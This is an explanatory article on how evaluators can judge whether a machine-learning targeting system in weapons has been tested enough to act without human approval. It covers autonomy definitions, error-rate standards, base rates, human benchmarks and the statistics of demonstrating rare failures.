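# Self-learning targeting systems: how to judge when a military learning system has enough data to act independently

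## What a learning targeting system is, and three meanings of "enough data"

A learning targeting system is a weapon or targeting aid that uses a model trained on data to recognise or choose targets. The model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. Engineers feed it labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the values until the model's labels mostly match the ones people gave, so nobody has to write down what a tank looks like. Armed forces use such models to search drone and satellite imagery and to keep a munition on its target in the last seconds of flight. In a few reported cases, the model also chooses what to attack, with no operator in contact with the weapon.

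That last use, independent engagement, means selecting and attacking a target without a person approving that attack. It is older than learned recognition. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis. But a radar transmits a signal that engineers can specify in advance, while a tank parked beside a barn has no such signal. When a weapon learns to recognize targets from examples, the case for letting it act alone depends heavily on what those examples were and how anyone checked the result.

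### From sensor to engagement

The chain starts with a sensor, usually a camera, an infrared imager or a radar, which produces a stream of frames. Detection means finding the parts of a frame that may contain something of interest. Classification gives each of those parts a label ("armoured vehicle", "lorry", "building") and a score for how strongly the image fits the label. At the decision step, software or a person checks the label and score against the rules in force, which can set a minimum score, limit the area in which objects may be engaged, or require someone's approval. Engagement runs from steering towards the object to detonation.

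Targeting systems use learned models mainly for detection and classification. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how soldiers, tanks and aircraft are recognised in live sensor feeds by deep-learning models, which are networks with many layers of adjustable values. Military decision aids go back to the 1970s, but the early ones relied on decision trees that specialists built by hand.

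The decision step may still be ordinary code that checks a threshold and a boundary on a map. This offers limited reassurance, because every step after classification depends on the label. A rule that permits attacks only on armoured vehicles does not protect a bus that the classifier has labelled an armoured vehicle.

### Who selects the target

The most widely used definitions of autonomy in weapons come from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop but which don't need that person's input to engage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have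 been selected by an operator", though it may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and home in by itself.

The difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is therefore who chooses the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is, so even a crude weapon can be autonomous. The same hardware can fall into either category, depending on whether someone permits it to choose targets itself. For example, the Altius drone, made by the American defence company Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission unaided. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator makes the final call on each target.

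These definitions date from January 2023 and are under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to update the directive, with a review every year after that.

Much military software that recognises targets is not a weapon. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes Maven as software that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual or significant activity. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (September 2026) cites a Pentagon official's count of more than 100,000 users.

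A false label in a decision aid can still lead to a wrongful attack. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the human tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, among the standing objections to such tools. But a person using the aid has a chance to catch the mistake, which is lost when a system engages targets independently. The distinction between decision aids and autonomous weapons may not last. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software which assigns targets and directs weapons should count as an autonomous weapon once it can do so without an operator.

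It is unclear how autonomous fielded weapons already are. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and Just Security relays reports that it can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. The CSIS paper states that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, with Russia the closest, but a few pages later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. It is clearer about narrower functions, and describes automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine. U.S. policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed any.

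### A notional system

A hypothetical weapon carries a camera and an infrared sensor and has permission to attack only armoured vehicles. A commander chooses the area it flies over and the hours it operates, then orders the launch. After that, nobody approves individual attacks.

Under Directive 3000.09 this weapon is autonomous because the commander has chosen only a class of target. The Department of Defense states that a general class, or even a particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group", whereas a particular formation of enemy tanks would be. If the commander sent the same weapon against one column that a reconnaissance aircraft had just found, it could count as semi-autonomous, though perhaps only briefly. Just Security describes a case in which drones set off after a tank formation sighted 20 minutes earlier and arrive to find that it has scattered. The directive leaves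 open whether they may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

The permission also leaves unclear what counts as a mistake. An armoured ambulance, a tank from the commander's own side and a tank whose crew is surrendering are all armoured vehicles. Attacking any of them would be a false engagement, meaning an attack on a person or object that was not a lawful, intended target, even if the classifier had identified the type of vehicle correctly. Recognition errors are therefore only some of the possible mistakes, but they are the ones that data measures most directly.

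### False positives, misses and test data

A recognition model can label a non-target as a target, which is a false positive, or fail to label a real target, which is a miss. Suppose evaluators show the notional system 1,000 images, 100 of armoured vehicles and 900 of other things. It correctly labels 90 of the 100, and it wrongly labels 18 of the 900 as armoured vehicles. Its miss rate is 10 per cent, and its false-positive rate, the share of non-targets that it labels as targets, is 2 per cent. Of the 108 images it labels as armoured vehicles, 18, or one in six, show something else.

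If the same system is used over farmland where only 10 of every 1,000 objects it examines are armoured vehicles, then at the same error rates it finds 9 of the 10. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 990, which is about 20, so more than two thirds of its alerts are now wrong. A false-positive rate therefore means little without an estimate of how many non-targets the system will examine for each real target.

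Designers can trade one error for the other by changing the score at which the system acts. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives and more misses. A weapon that never fires produces no false positives but has no military use. The Department of Defense directive excludes this extreme by defining minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not give a number for the acceptable level.

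All these rates have to come from test data, which are examples the model did not learn from. A model can perform very well on its training data by fitting accidental details. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on snow, for example, snow may raise the model's score for "tank". Its performance on the training pictures would not reveal this, but new pictures might if some of them show tanks on grass.

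### Frozen models and learning in service

The popular phrase "self-learning weapon" blurs the distinction between frozen models and models that learn in service. A frozen model stops learning before the weapon enters service and changes only when engineers deliberately install an update. A model that learns in service keeps changing its values after fielding in response to what the system meets. Legal writers call this in situ learning, and engineers call it online learning. The distinction matters a good deal to an evaluator because a test of a frozen model examines the model that will be used, while a test of a model that learns in service examines only its starting point.

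Public sources do not state which kind fielded weapons use, but the limited evidence points towards frozen models. A Department of Defense directive requires fresh testing of any change to a system after its initial operational tests, to make sure that safety features have not degraded. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of what could cause such a change. A weapon that altered itself on every sortie would fit badly under that rule, and the changes might also need legal review. The directive also calls for tests that the software "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which suggests updates that people prepare and install. This inference is based on American rules, so it is weak evidence of other countries' practice.

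There is a physical reason to expect the same thing. A missile or an attack drone destroys itself when it hits, so it cannot carry a lesson into another engagement. Engineers have to receive its sensor data before they can use it to retrain the model for the weapons still in store. The CSIS paper describes Russia as "learning from every engagement", but the learner there is Russia, including its units and engineers, so the model in every drone could still be frozen.

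### Enough to train, to test and to go on trusting

"Enough data" can refer to the training set. In this sense, developers have enough when more examples no longer noticeably improve the model's performance on pictures it has not seen. This is an engineering judgement about when to stop collecting data, but a model can stop improving while it still performs poorly.

To an evaluator, "enough data" means enough test results to show that errors are as rare as someone claims. This depends on how many separate trials there were, how many of them involved non-targets, and how closely the conditions resembled those of use. The size of the training set does not matter here, because it does not show whether a model has faced a demanding test or could pass one.

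"Enough data" can also mean enough experience in use to justify continuing to trust the system. A commander whose unit has had the weapon for a year must judge this when the enemy repaints its vehicles or the season changes. The training set and the original test are not enough to judge by, because both were complete before the change.

The first of these is easily used in place of the others, as a South Korean anti-tank missile shows. In December 2022 the country's arms procurement agency, DAPA, announced that it had finished developing the Cheongeom, a missile for light attack helicopters. Udoshi reported in *South Korea completes development of Cheongeom ATGM* that DAPA credited the missile with "deep learning of over 800,000 frames of target images", which let it capture fixed targets without the operator in an emergency. Normally the crew locks the missile on to a target before launch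 and, according to the South Korean news outlet Aju Daily, can choose a new one in flight through a cable that trails behind the missile. In American terms this is mostly a semi-autonomous weapon, though the status of its emergency mode would depend on how far the seeker selects targets itself.

The 800,000 frames are not separate examples. If they came from video at 30 frames per second, they would amount to about seven and a half hours of footage, and successive frames of one parked tank are nearly the same picture. DAPA's announcement did not give the number of different vehicles, places or kinds of weather. It described the frames as images of targets, but a false-positive rate has to come from images of things that are not targets. The announcement included neither a false-positive rate nor a miss rate. These omissions don't suggest that the missile is unreliable, since DAPA may hold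 excellent test results that it has not published. But the number of frames only describes what went into the model, and an outsider cannot use it to judge how often the seeker would settle on the wrong object.

The Cheongeom was tested separately and passed a combat suitability assessment in December 2022. A helicopter fired one in the final certification test on 10 March 2026. DAPA reported that the missile hit its target accurately under simulated operating conditions (Kadidal, 2026, *South Korea completes Cheongeom missile final certification*). The hit is good evidence that the seeker, motor and controls work together against that target, but weak evidence about the emergency mode, in which the seeker might capture a nearby lorry or bus instead.

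Experience in use could not exist yet, since DAPA described the March test as a check before deployment. Once a weapon is in service, someone has to collect that experience by recording what the system flagged, finding out afterwards what the object really was, and looking for the targets it missed, which leave no wreck to inspect. The Department of Defense requires this general kind of monitoring for its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but the arrangements can be vague in practice. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed officials on 10 American military AI projects, some still at an early stage, and that officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Under such arrangements, a unit could fly the notional system for a year and gain hardly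 any evidence about its errors.

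## Stating the standard the system must meet

Evaluators cannot judge a system's errors until someone writes down how many are too many. "The system shall reliably tell military vehicles from civilian ones" sets no such limit, so no test result could show that a system had failed to meet it. A testable standard states which errors count and how to express their rate, for example per object seen, engagement, hour or mission. It also states how confident evaluators must be in the result and defines the operating envelope, meaning the places, times, weather, target types and other conditions in which the system may act.

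### Requirements too vague to test

Military buyers often fail to write standards like this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, subjective or untestable. Its example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without touching anything else. The requirement "The arm shall not contact objects" also forbids it to touch the tool. A list of objects to avoid will leave out something that later appears on the bench. If the engineers remove every clause that looks untestable, only a general aim is left, and the designer can't tell what to build.

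A rule that permits attacks only on armoured vehicles has similar gaps. A list of vehicle types will omit a lorry that a local workshop has covered in steel plate, while the general term "armoured vehicles" includes armoured ambulances. The guidebook attributes part of the problem to assumptions that people normally leave unstated because others will infer them. A gunner knows without being told not to fire at the tank outside a war museum, but a designer has to write that restriction into the software or keep the weapon away from the museum.

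The Department of Defense advises programmes to state what a system should do rather than how, and to specify which decisions the system will make. Goals should be measurable where possible, and programmes should record the operating limits they have assumed. The department also wants them to document, before deployment, how much risk they will accept. Doing this before testing also makes sense, because a team that sets its risk limit after seeing the results can choose one the system has already met.

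### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is a poor measure when targets are rare, as they usually are. Suppose the notional system searches a district where 20 of the 20,000 objects are armoured vehicles, its targets. It finds 95 per cent of them, which is 19, and has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, so it also labels about 200 of the other 19,980 objects as targets. Under 9 per cent of its roughly 219 target labels are correct. Its accuracy is still 99 per cent, because it correctly labelled nearly all the houses, tractors and lorries as non-targets.

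| Version of the system | Correct target labels | Wrong target labels | Share of target labels that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 1 in 100 | 19 | about 200 | under 9% | 99.0% |
| False-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 | 19 | about 2 | roughly 90% | 99.99% |
| False-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 | 19 | about 0.2 | roughly 99% | 99.99% |
| Never labels anything a target | 0 | 0 | none to count | 99.9% |

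By accuracy, a system that never finds a target beats the first version. The useful figure is in the fourth column, which engineers call precision. If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *d* the share of targets that the system finds and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When targets are rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so precision depends mostly on the ratio of *f* to *pd*. Here *pd* is 0.001 × 0.95, or 0.00095. A false-positive rate of 0.01 is more than ten times that, so wrong labels outnumber right ones by more than ten to one.

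As in the farmland example, the same error rates give worse results where targets are scarcer. If only 2 of the 20 vehicles remain, the 1-in-10,000 version finds about 2 targets and still mislabels about 2 other objects, so about half of its target labels are wrong. A requirement for 90 per cent precision is therefore incomplete without a limit on how rare the targets may be.

### Errors per object, engagement, hour or mission

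A label only does harm if it leads to an attack. Suppose the notional weapon is a drone that dives on the first object it labels as a target, and that it meets objects in no particular order. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the commander would see about nine launches in ten end with an attack on something that is not a target, even though the manufacturer could truthfully report one error per hundred non-targets.

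Each unit suits a different purpose. Errors per object help engineers compare two models on the same pictures, if they agree whether a lorry seen in thirty frames counts once or thirty times. Errors per hour suit a system that guards a fixed area, though the figure rises with traffic. A commander who authorises whole missions needs errors per mission, but a limit that sounds modest per mission can be extremely strict per object. If no more than one mission in 1,000 may end in a false engagement, and the weapon examines 20,000 objects on each mission, it must mislabel no more than about one object in 20 million, assuming that every wrong label leads to an attack.

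The wartime record of Patriot, an American air-defence system, shows how much the unit of measurement matters. Patriot, which entered service in the early 1980s, did not recognise targets from pictures, but its operators also had to pick out a few enemy targets among many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles but also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

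John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements and hit friendly aircraft in two, a rate of 18 per cent. The same two mistakes come to about 1 in 20,000 coalition flights. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, which makes the rate roughly one in a million sightings. The Board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", while Hawley called its rate of attacks on friendly aircraft unacceptable. Both judgements fit the events, but a standard written only per sighting would have hidden the problem that alarmed the Army. The 18 per cent rate is uncertain, however, because with only 11 engagements it could easily have come out much higher or lower.

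### Errors that an average hides

A single false-positive rate treats all mistakes alike. Suppose 2 of the 20,000 objects in the district are armoured ambulances, and the system labels both as targets every time but makes no other mistakes. Its false-positive rate is about 1 in 10,000, so it matches the second row of the table while marking every ambulance for attack. If evaluators score only the type of vehicle, they won't count these errors at all. A standard can address this by counting false engagements as well as wrong labels, and by setting separate limits for ambulances and other specially protected objects.

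The operating envelope determines which of these mistakes the system can make. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that combat between aircraft over the open ocean requires far less ability to recognise civilians than fighting in a city. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher (2013) argue in *Out of the Loop* that a weapon that can't reliably distinguish civilians from combatants could still be lawful where there are no civilians, but its users must be able to confine it to that area and arguably to a limited time, since few places stay free of civilians.

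A standard that covers a narrow range of operating conditions is easier to write and to meet, but it can leave out conditions the weapon will face. Good results on dry farmland in June, for example, do not establish how well a system will perform on the same farmland in January. The Department of Defense cautions that narrowing the operating conditions to simplify a requirement may leave the requirement inadequate.

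The last choice is the level of confidence, which is needed because a poor system can pass a test by luck. "No more than 1 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence" means that a system whose true rate was above the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. This confidence level is a property of the test and is unrelated to the score that the classifier gives a picture. Raising the confidence level or lowering the limit requires more trials.

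A complete standard for the notional system might therefore read: "Over open farmland, in daylight and without snow, with no more than 1,000 other objects for each target, the system shall find at least 80 per cent of armoured vehicles, and no more than one mission in 1,000 shall end in a false engagement, at 95 per cent confidence." An evaluator could test this standard in principle, but would still need a reason for choosing one mission in 1,000 over one in 100 or one in a million.

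### Where the limit could come from

One option is to require a system to do better than the weapon it replaces, which has some basis in law. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that an attacker must choose the means likely to cause the least harm to civilians without giving up military advantage. Using an autonomous weapon is therefore unlawful if an available weapon under human control would do less harm, is at least as likely to succeed, and poses no significant risk to its operator. They add that the autonomous weapon may be the one that does less harm, in which case a ban would expose civilians to a worse weapon.

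That rule applies to one attack at a time, and it works less well as a standard for buying weapons. An old weapon may set a very low standard, and a new one may also fly missions that nobody would have attempted before. Suppose the old weapon harms civilians in 2 per cent of attacks and the new one in 1 per cent. If the force attacks three times as often because the new weapon is cheap and needs no radio link, the number of attacks that harm civilians rises by half.

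An absolute limit on expected harm would account for the number of missions. Expected harm is the number of missions, multiplied by the chance that a mission ends in a false engagement, multiplied by the average number of people hurt when one does. If one mission in 1,000 ends in a false engagement, and each false engagement hurts five people on average, 2,000 missions would be expected to hurt ten people. Having to defend that figure in advance may be one reason for a government not to publish it.

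Explosives provide a precedent for a numerical limit. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) is a paper written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. It notes that US forces field systems containing energetic materials, such as explosives, only after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure typically below 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. No feasible number of tests could demonstrate such rates, so engineers argue from all the evidence they have. The limit of 1 wrong label in 20 million objects is stricter still. But explosives are far better understood than trained classifiers, and Sparrow and colleagues warn that testers of an autonomous system usually don't know how often it will meet each kind of situation. The precedent is therefore a good argument for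 setting a numerical limit, but it gives less reason to believe that a learning targeting system has met that limit.

A fixed limit also can't replace the legal rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. How much harm the rule allows depends on the target. A government could still adopt a fixed limit as policy, just as rules of engagement often restrict soldiers more than the law does.

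The standard can also have no numerical limit. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets none, and the law of war holds commanders to what was reasonable in the circumstances. A standard without numbers leaves room for judgement about situations that a table of rates doesn't cover. But two evaluators could disagree about whether the same results meet it, and neither could show that the other was wrong. A force could combine the two approaches by using a numerical limit to decide whether a weapon is eligible for use, then relying on a commander's judgement about each mission.

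### The case for a human benchmark

The most widely discussed standard is that the system should do at least as well as a trained person. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has long argued for this comparison. He starts from the harm that people already do, and in a published debate on lethal autonomous weapons he calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". In a later lecture, *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant* (2016), he suggests that if such weapons could reduce civilian deaths, there might be a moral duty to use them, much as Human Rights Watch has favoured precision-guided munitions in cities. He also warns against hasty deployment.

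Arkin's claim in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2014) is conditional, because he leaves open whether robots can follow the law of war as well as human soldiers do. He also wants to confine them to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter, and to high-intensity warfare between states.

Schmitt and Thurnher reach a similar benchmark from the law, which does not require perfection from people or machines. They recall that in 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. In 1994, American fighter pilots made a close visual pass over two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. These cases show that human control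 does not guarantee correct identification. They do not give a human error rate, because nobody has compared them with the number of correct identifications by crews in similar situations.

### Measuring the human

To use the benchmark, evaluators need the human error rate. A Department of Defense guidebook recommends taking baselines from existing training and proficiency standards and requiring autonomous systems to match or exceed them. It also lists the weaknesses of this method: relevant human standards may not exist, some depend on expert opinion, and they may not fit what a new system does. The guidebook gives no measured human error rates and describes the tools for applying these standards as still in development.

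Evaluators also have to decide whose performance to use as the benchmark. An analyst with a clear image and ten minutes to study it will make fewer mistakes than a frightened crew with seconds to act. A benchmark based on the analyst might exclude a weapon that would have outperformed the crew of the *Vincennes*, but almost any system could meet one based on that crew. The fairest simple test gives people and the system the same recorded sensor data and the same time limit. This compares how well they recognise objects, but it can't reproduce the fear of being killed, and it stops people doing much of what they would do in the field, such as flying round for a second look or asking another unit what it can see.

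### Objections to the benchmark

One objection is that targeting involves judgements that no recognition test measures. Distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects, can depend on whether a tank crew is surrendering. Proportionality requires someone to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher quote Human Rights Watch's argument that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the human psychological processes needed for this weighing.

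They reply that people will still make these judgements, but earlier. Before launch, a commander could decide how much civilian harm destroying one tank would justify, set a conservative limit in the software, and choose not to deploy the weapon if even that limit was too high for the day's fighting. Anderson and colleagues add that proportionality has no accepted formula, and that many military lawyers doubt whether human soldiers can apply it either.

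This reply is convincing for tanks in an empty desert, where there is little to weigh, but less so in a town, where a judgement made at launch can become outdated during the mission. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the longer a system operates after its last human input, the greater the risk of results its commander did not foresee. The reply also does not address the surrendering crew, whose status changes after the commander has decided. An evaluator who accepts it should therefore test for surrender separately and limit how long the weapon may search.

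A second objection is that some errors do more harm than others. Bombing a bus is irreversible, while a missed tank may be attacked later. Let *B* be the benefit of a correct attack and *C* the harm of a false engagement. If the probability that the object is a lawful target is *p*, attacking is worthwhile on average only when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a false engagement is nine times as bad as a correct attack is good, *p* must exceed 90 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, *p* must exceed 99 per cent. The 1-in-10,000 version of the notional system barely passes the first test and fails the second. A system could therefore make as many mistakes as a person and still be worse, if more of its mistakes were false engagements.

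The law allows wrongly attacking and wrongly holding fire to be weighted differently, but it doesn't set the ratio. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker must hold back when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, which depends on the value of the target, the danger to friendly forces and the chance of attacking later. They note that an unmanned weapon can hold its fire until someone shoots at it, since it has no life to protect. This answers the objection, but it also undermines the human average as a benchmark. Soldiers sometimes fire despite serious doubt because waiting might kill them. A machine that only matched their error rate would be allowed the same mistakes without facing the danger that excused them.

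The third objection is that machines repeat mistakes faster and more uniformly than people do. A person who misidentifies 1 object in 100 and examines 20 a day makes about one mistake every five days. A system with the same error rate that examines 20,000 a day makes about 200 mistakes a day, so a system that is "as good as a human" per object can make a thousand times as many errors. People also tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps at the same moment across a whole force.

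The standard should apply the human benchmark per mission, or to the whole campaign, instead of per object. It should also require safeguards that stop some wrong labels from becoming attacks. After the Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board recommended repairing the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, setting up safe corridors for their return and giving operators more control over firing. Under independent engagement, operators don't control individual attacks, so the force has to rely more on the other two safeguards. A cap on attacks per weapon also helps, but it does not contain a fault that all the weapons share. If a force launches 500 copies of the notional drone and all of them mistake the same model of bus for an armoured carrier, a cap of one attack each still permits 500 false engagements. The standard therefore needs a limit for the whole force as well as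 for each weapon.

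## How many tests a claimed error rate needs

An evaluator who has a written limit on the error rate can calculate how many tests it takes to show that a system meets it. Suppose each test shows the notional system one object that is not a target, and let *p* be its true false-positive rate. If the tests are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance of no errors in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that mislabels 1 non-target in 1,000 will get through 100 tests without an error about 90 per cent of the time, so 100 tests without an error are weak evidence that a system's rate is below 1 in 1,000.

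### Tests with no errors

For 95 per cent confidence, a system exactly at the limit must have only a 5 per cent chance of finishing without an error, so evaluators solve

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 error-free tests, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Conversely, after *n* tests without an error, an evaluator can claim a rate no higher than about 3/*n*.

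The draft standard for the notional system allowed no more than one mission in 1,000 to end in a false engagement. Demonstrating that rate by flying would take 2,995 missions without a false engagement, or about 300 days at ten flights a day.

Public tests of other kinds of AI are often too short to support claims of low error rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers from language models. A model that gave a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would have a 73 per cent chance of giving none on one popular set of 313 prompts. The largest set the paper reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect score on it supports only a claim that the rate of harmful answers is below about 1 in 700.

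### Tests with some errors

Evaluators can continue after a single error, but they then need more tests to support the same claimed error rate. The table shows how many independent tests they need at 95 per cent confidence for each number of observed errors.

| Errors observed | Tests needed for 1 in 1,000 | Tests needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | about 47,400 |
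| 2 | about 6,290 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | about 7,750 | about 77,500 |

The zero-error test is the shortest, but it often fails systems that are better than the limit. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 29,956 tests without an error. To give that system an 80 per cent chance of passing, evaluators would need to run about 194,000 tests and allow up to 12 errors. A developer who expects the zero-error test therefore has to build a system far better than the limit. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would fail about a quarter of the time.

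Some methods proposed for testing AI work poorly when errors are this rare. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the observed error rate and the width of the uncertainty around it to calculate how many randomly chosen cases a test needs. Its formula is a large-sample approximation that gives zero uncertainty if the test produces no errors. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) recommends bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test results to see how much the score varies. But every sample drawn from 1,000 error-free results is error-free too, so basic bootstrapping also gives zero uncertainty. Both methods suit products that fail fairly often, but for a weapon, evaluators should use the Clopper-Pearson bound, the exact calculation behind the table.

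Assessors also need to count false positives and misses separately, because four errors in a targeting system's log could be four tanks it missed or four buses it would have attacked. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies driving records that show when software failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. It finds that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

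### Claims about each condition

Suppose the operating envelope covers four seasons and five kinds of terrain, which makes 20 combinations, and the standard requires a false-positive rate below 1 in 10,000 in each. Evaluators then need 29,956 error-free tests in every combination, or about 599,000 in all. If they spread only 29,956 tests evenly over the 20, each combination gets about 1,500, which supports a claim of only 1 in 500. The system could pass overall and still mislabel 1 lorry in 500 over woodland in winter.

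In *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a briefing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2019) warns that testers of autonomous systems can't test a few conditions and assume that the system behaves similarly in between. They don't know all the factors that matter, and they can't assume that behaviour changes smoothly from one tested point to the next. Engineers can make this assumption about a bridge, since one that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will also hold 15. But a classifier that works at noon and at dusk might still fail in the late afternoon, when long shadows change the outline of a vehicle.

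A force might also run the 20 tests and permit the weapon to operate only where it passed, but this gives a poor system 20 chances to pass by luck. If its true error rate were exactly at the limit in every combination, it would have a 64 per cent chance of passing in at least one. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, evaluators would have to double the length of every test, for a total of about 1.2 million. They don't need this correction if the system must pass in all 20, because a single bad condition is enough to fail it.

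### Correlated images

All these figures assume independent tests, and images from the same flight are not independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. One is that conditions change gradually, so a system that enters a situation it handles badly tends to stay in it for a while. A drone that mistakes a combine harvester for an armoured vehicle will probably make the same mistake in the next frame.

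Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of images per flight and *ρ* is the correlation between errors within a flight. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the system gets all the images from a flight right or all of them wrong. Suppose evaluators have 30,000 images from 300 flights, 100 from each, and the correlation is 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7, so the images count as about 980 independent ones. After an error-free test, an evaluator who ignored the correlation would claim an error rate below 1 in 10,000, but the data support only a rate below about 1 in 330.

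Taking more images on the same flights hardly helps. At this correlation, 300 flights can never provide more information than 1,000 independent images, however many images each flight produces. To match 29,956 independent tests, the evaluators would need about 9,200 flights of 100 images each.

The correlation is uncertain. At 0.1, the same 30,000 images would be worth about 2,750 independent ones, and at 0.5 only about 600. Evaluators can't tell which value is right from an error-free test, because it contains no errors to compare. They would have to estimate the correlation from an earlier version of the system that did make errors. A more cautious approach is to treat each flight as one test. If the 300 flights are independent and none contains an error, evaluators can claim that fewer than 1 flight in 100 would contain one. But the flights may resemble one another, for example if they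 all passed over the same dozen vehicles at one training ground.

Repeated attempts also cause problems in evaluations of other AI systems. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results published by AI developers and found that one from OpenAI came from repeated attempts at a single task. In a Google Gemini report, each challenge counted as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. The paper concludes that such counts can't simply be treated as counts of independent trials. It adds that an error rate reported as 0 per cent without the number of trials does not establish that there were no errors, since the figure may be rounded.

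### Error rates too low to test

Aircraft software engineers met these limits decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. It would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Observing one failure would therefore take an average of more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

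Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if evaluators start with no opinion about a system and watch it run for some period without failure, they can give it only an even chance of running that long again without failure. A thousand hours without failure is therefore good evidence about roughly the next thousand hours, but not about the next million.

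*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND Corporation, applied the zero-error formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. A large commercial fleet could cover the distance sooner, but only after the cars were in public use.

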